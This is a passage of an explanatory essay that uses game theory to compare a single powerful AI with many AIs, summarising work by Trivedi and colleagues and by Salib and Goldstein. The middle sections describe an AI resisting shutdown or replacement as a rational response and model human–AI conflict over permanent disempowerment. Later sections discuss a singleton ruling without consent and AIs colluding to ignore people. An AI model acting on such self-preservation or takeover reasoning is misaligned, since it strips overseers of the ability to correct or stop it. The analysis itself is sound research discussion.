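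The second condition doesn't always hold. If an AI announces that everyone should drive on the left, the announcement works because people adapt to it. Self-undermining is a danger when the AI's interests conflict with other people's, as in the tax example, but much less so in a pure coordination game.

Some responses are slow and hard to notice. Trivedi and colleagues imagine hospitals in which AI marks up every scan. Junior radiologists learn to see what the AI marks, while senior ones lose practice and catch fewer of its mistakes. The AI then learns from doctors who mostly confirm its suggestions. Without anyone intending it, the AI has weakened the independent judgment that could have corrected it.

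### Why prediction may not be enough

An AI that knew how people would respond to the tax could set it at 50% and raise as much as possible. Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could solve the whole problem by predicting everyone's responses. No data exist on how the world responds to a system unlike any before it. People may also react to the prediction itself, as when an election forecast leads voters to support the underdog. And the number of possible combinations of responses grows so quickly that the AI would have to simplify, usually by treating some responses as fixed.

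These difficulties make prediction less reliable, but not useless. A forecaster can take the forecast's own effect into account. Suppose forecasting x% support for a candidate makes the actual support (65 − 0.3x)%. A forecast of 50% then comes true. The forecaster has to know how voters respond to forecasts, and could learn this from earlier elections. An AI could similarly learn how people respond to a policy by introducing it in small steps. That is much harder when the first mistake is irreversible, or when opponents hide their responses until they matter.

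Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even perfect predictions would not give an AI the right to decide for everyone. People need a way to challenge decisions, contribute what they know and demand reasons. They disagree about values, and an AI that maximises one objective settles those disagreements for them. It may also change what they want, so satisfying their later preferences doesn't prove that it served them well. If people consider an arrangement illegitimate, they may resist it or withdraw, and coordination may break down.

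This is a good reason for a benevolent planner to let people take part, especially since they may hold information it can't get otherwise. It limits a singleton less if the singleton doesn't care about legitimacy. A singleton that can prevent resistance and doesn't need anyone's cooperation can stay in control without being accepted.

### Would many AIs fail in worse ways?

Trivedi and colleagues answer the objection that many AIs would be more dangerous than one well-aligned AI because they can race to the bottom, collude or reach a deadlock, and overseers have to watch all of them. They accept that such failures happen and that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing. But they reject the comparison, because a single AI faces the same interactions when it enters a world of people, institutions and other AIs. If its designers ignored those interactions, the problems will appear after release,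 when they are hardest to fix. They add that a single AI is a single point of failure, and that societies already have tools for governing many agents, such as regulation and reputation systems.

The first part of this reply works well against one powerful AI among many other agents, but less well against a true singleton, which has no equal competitors, although people would still respond to it. It also doesn't show that having many AIs is better, because developers could train a single AI with people and other systems that adapt to it, and could build many AIs that each ignore the others. Trivedi and colleagues identify a fault in how developers design an AI, and changing the number of AIs doesn't remove it.

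Their point about single points of failure depends on whether the remaining parts of a system can take over when one fails. They cite the internet, immune systems and ecosystems as examples of resilience. But adding parts makes a breakdown more likely if one failure can spread to all the others. They also cite the 2010 Flash Crash, in which interactions between automated trading programs destabilised the stock market.

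They also doubt that competition will make AIs cooperative without further help. AIs may not meet the conditions for cooperation in repeated play, because they may be anonymous, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. A group of AIs might therefore not reliably yield the 4 assumed earlier unless somebody builds and maintains the institutions that make cooperation possible. Their reply refutes the claim that one AI is safer simply because there is only one, but it leaves open how well a group of AIs would do.

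### The prisoners' dilemma between people and an AI

Having a single AI may end conflicts between AIs but still leave a conflict between that AI and people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this conflict as a prisoners' dilemma between humans and an AI with different goals, where defecting means trying to disempower the other side permanently.

They trace the problem partly to the law. Today an AI is its developer's property. The developer has a strong reason to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from the developer's. If an AI shares 40% of the developer's goals, a replacement that shares 80% is much more valuable to the developer. The AI has a reason to resist because it can't achieve its goals after a shutdown, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. Threatening further punishment does little to deter the AI, because it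 already expects to lose everything.

A promise of peace doesn't solve the problem either. If one side broke it and won, nobody would be left to sue the winner. A law against shutting down AIs would have a similar problem, because the AI couldn't be sure people would keep the law as its abilities grew. Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AIs could then make many small exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer treatment. Courts could enforce each one, and the prospect of future trade would give each side less reason to attack.

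With the usual payoffs, peace is worth 3 to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5. Trade therefore has to add at least 2 to the value of peace. If trade gives each side 0.25 a year, and each values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff now, all future trade is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5. Peace is then worth 5.5, so neither side gains by attacking first.

This turns the prisoners' dilemma into a stag hunt, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. With trade worth 2.5, peace is the better choice only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to stay peaceful. If trade gave each side 1 a year, the required chance would fall to one in nine. Peace therefore requires less trust when there is more trade, but it still requires some.

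The proposal also requires people to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they still could, even if AIs became better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or make 10 repairs, while a person can make only one repair. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it makes, so it gains by giving a person fewer than 10 units to make the repair instead.

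But the person also uses land and energy. If the AI could use them to produce 20 units of research an hour, it would gain more by taking them than by buying the repair. It might also build another machine to do repairs, which could mean giving up less than 10 units of research per repair. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people whose property is secure, but not a reason to respect their property.

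Salib and Goldstein assume an AI that is only moderately powerful. Their proposal is therefore most relevant before any AI becomes a singleton, while independent courts can still enforce contracts against AIs. A singleton would control the courts or could ignore them.

### When the weaker side cannot refuse

In the ultimatum game, the responder gets a share only because refusing would reduce the proposer's payoff. Suppose the responder can destroy L of the 100 by refusing. The proposer gets 100 − x if the responder accepts an offer of x, and 100 − L if it refuses, so a proposer that cares only about its own share will never offer more than L.

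In the standard game, L is 100, so the responder could hold out for almost everything if the proposer believed it would refuse anything less. If the responder could destroy only 30, it could get at most 30. If it could destroy nothing, the proposer could take the whole amount, and the ultimatum game would become a dictator game, in which one player chooses the split and the other has no move.

People can refuse today because those in power need them. They can stop working, withhold information or leave for another country. Hibbard warns that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. If AI replaced workers in the same way, a strike would hurt the rulers less. The loss of skills that worries Trivedi and colleagues would also weaken people's position, because an official with the legal right to overrule an AI can't use that right well without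 understanding the decision. L could therefore fall towards zero without any attack.

If a singleton could override people's refusal, the participation constraint would no longer protect them. The singleton might still treat them generously, but only if its goal included their interests or it had bound itself in advance. A bargain that people struck while they still had power would need the same kind of binding, because otherwise the singleton could reopen it once they had lost that power.

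Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that people keep the power to refuse, since the AIs could agree among themselves to ignore people. But rivalry between AIs can make a weak party's support valuable. If two hostile AIs have 50 and 47 units of military power and people have 5, each AI has a reason to bid for people's support. If one AI had all 97 units, people would have almost nothing to bargain with.
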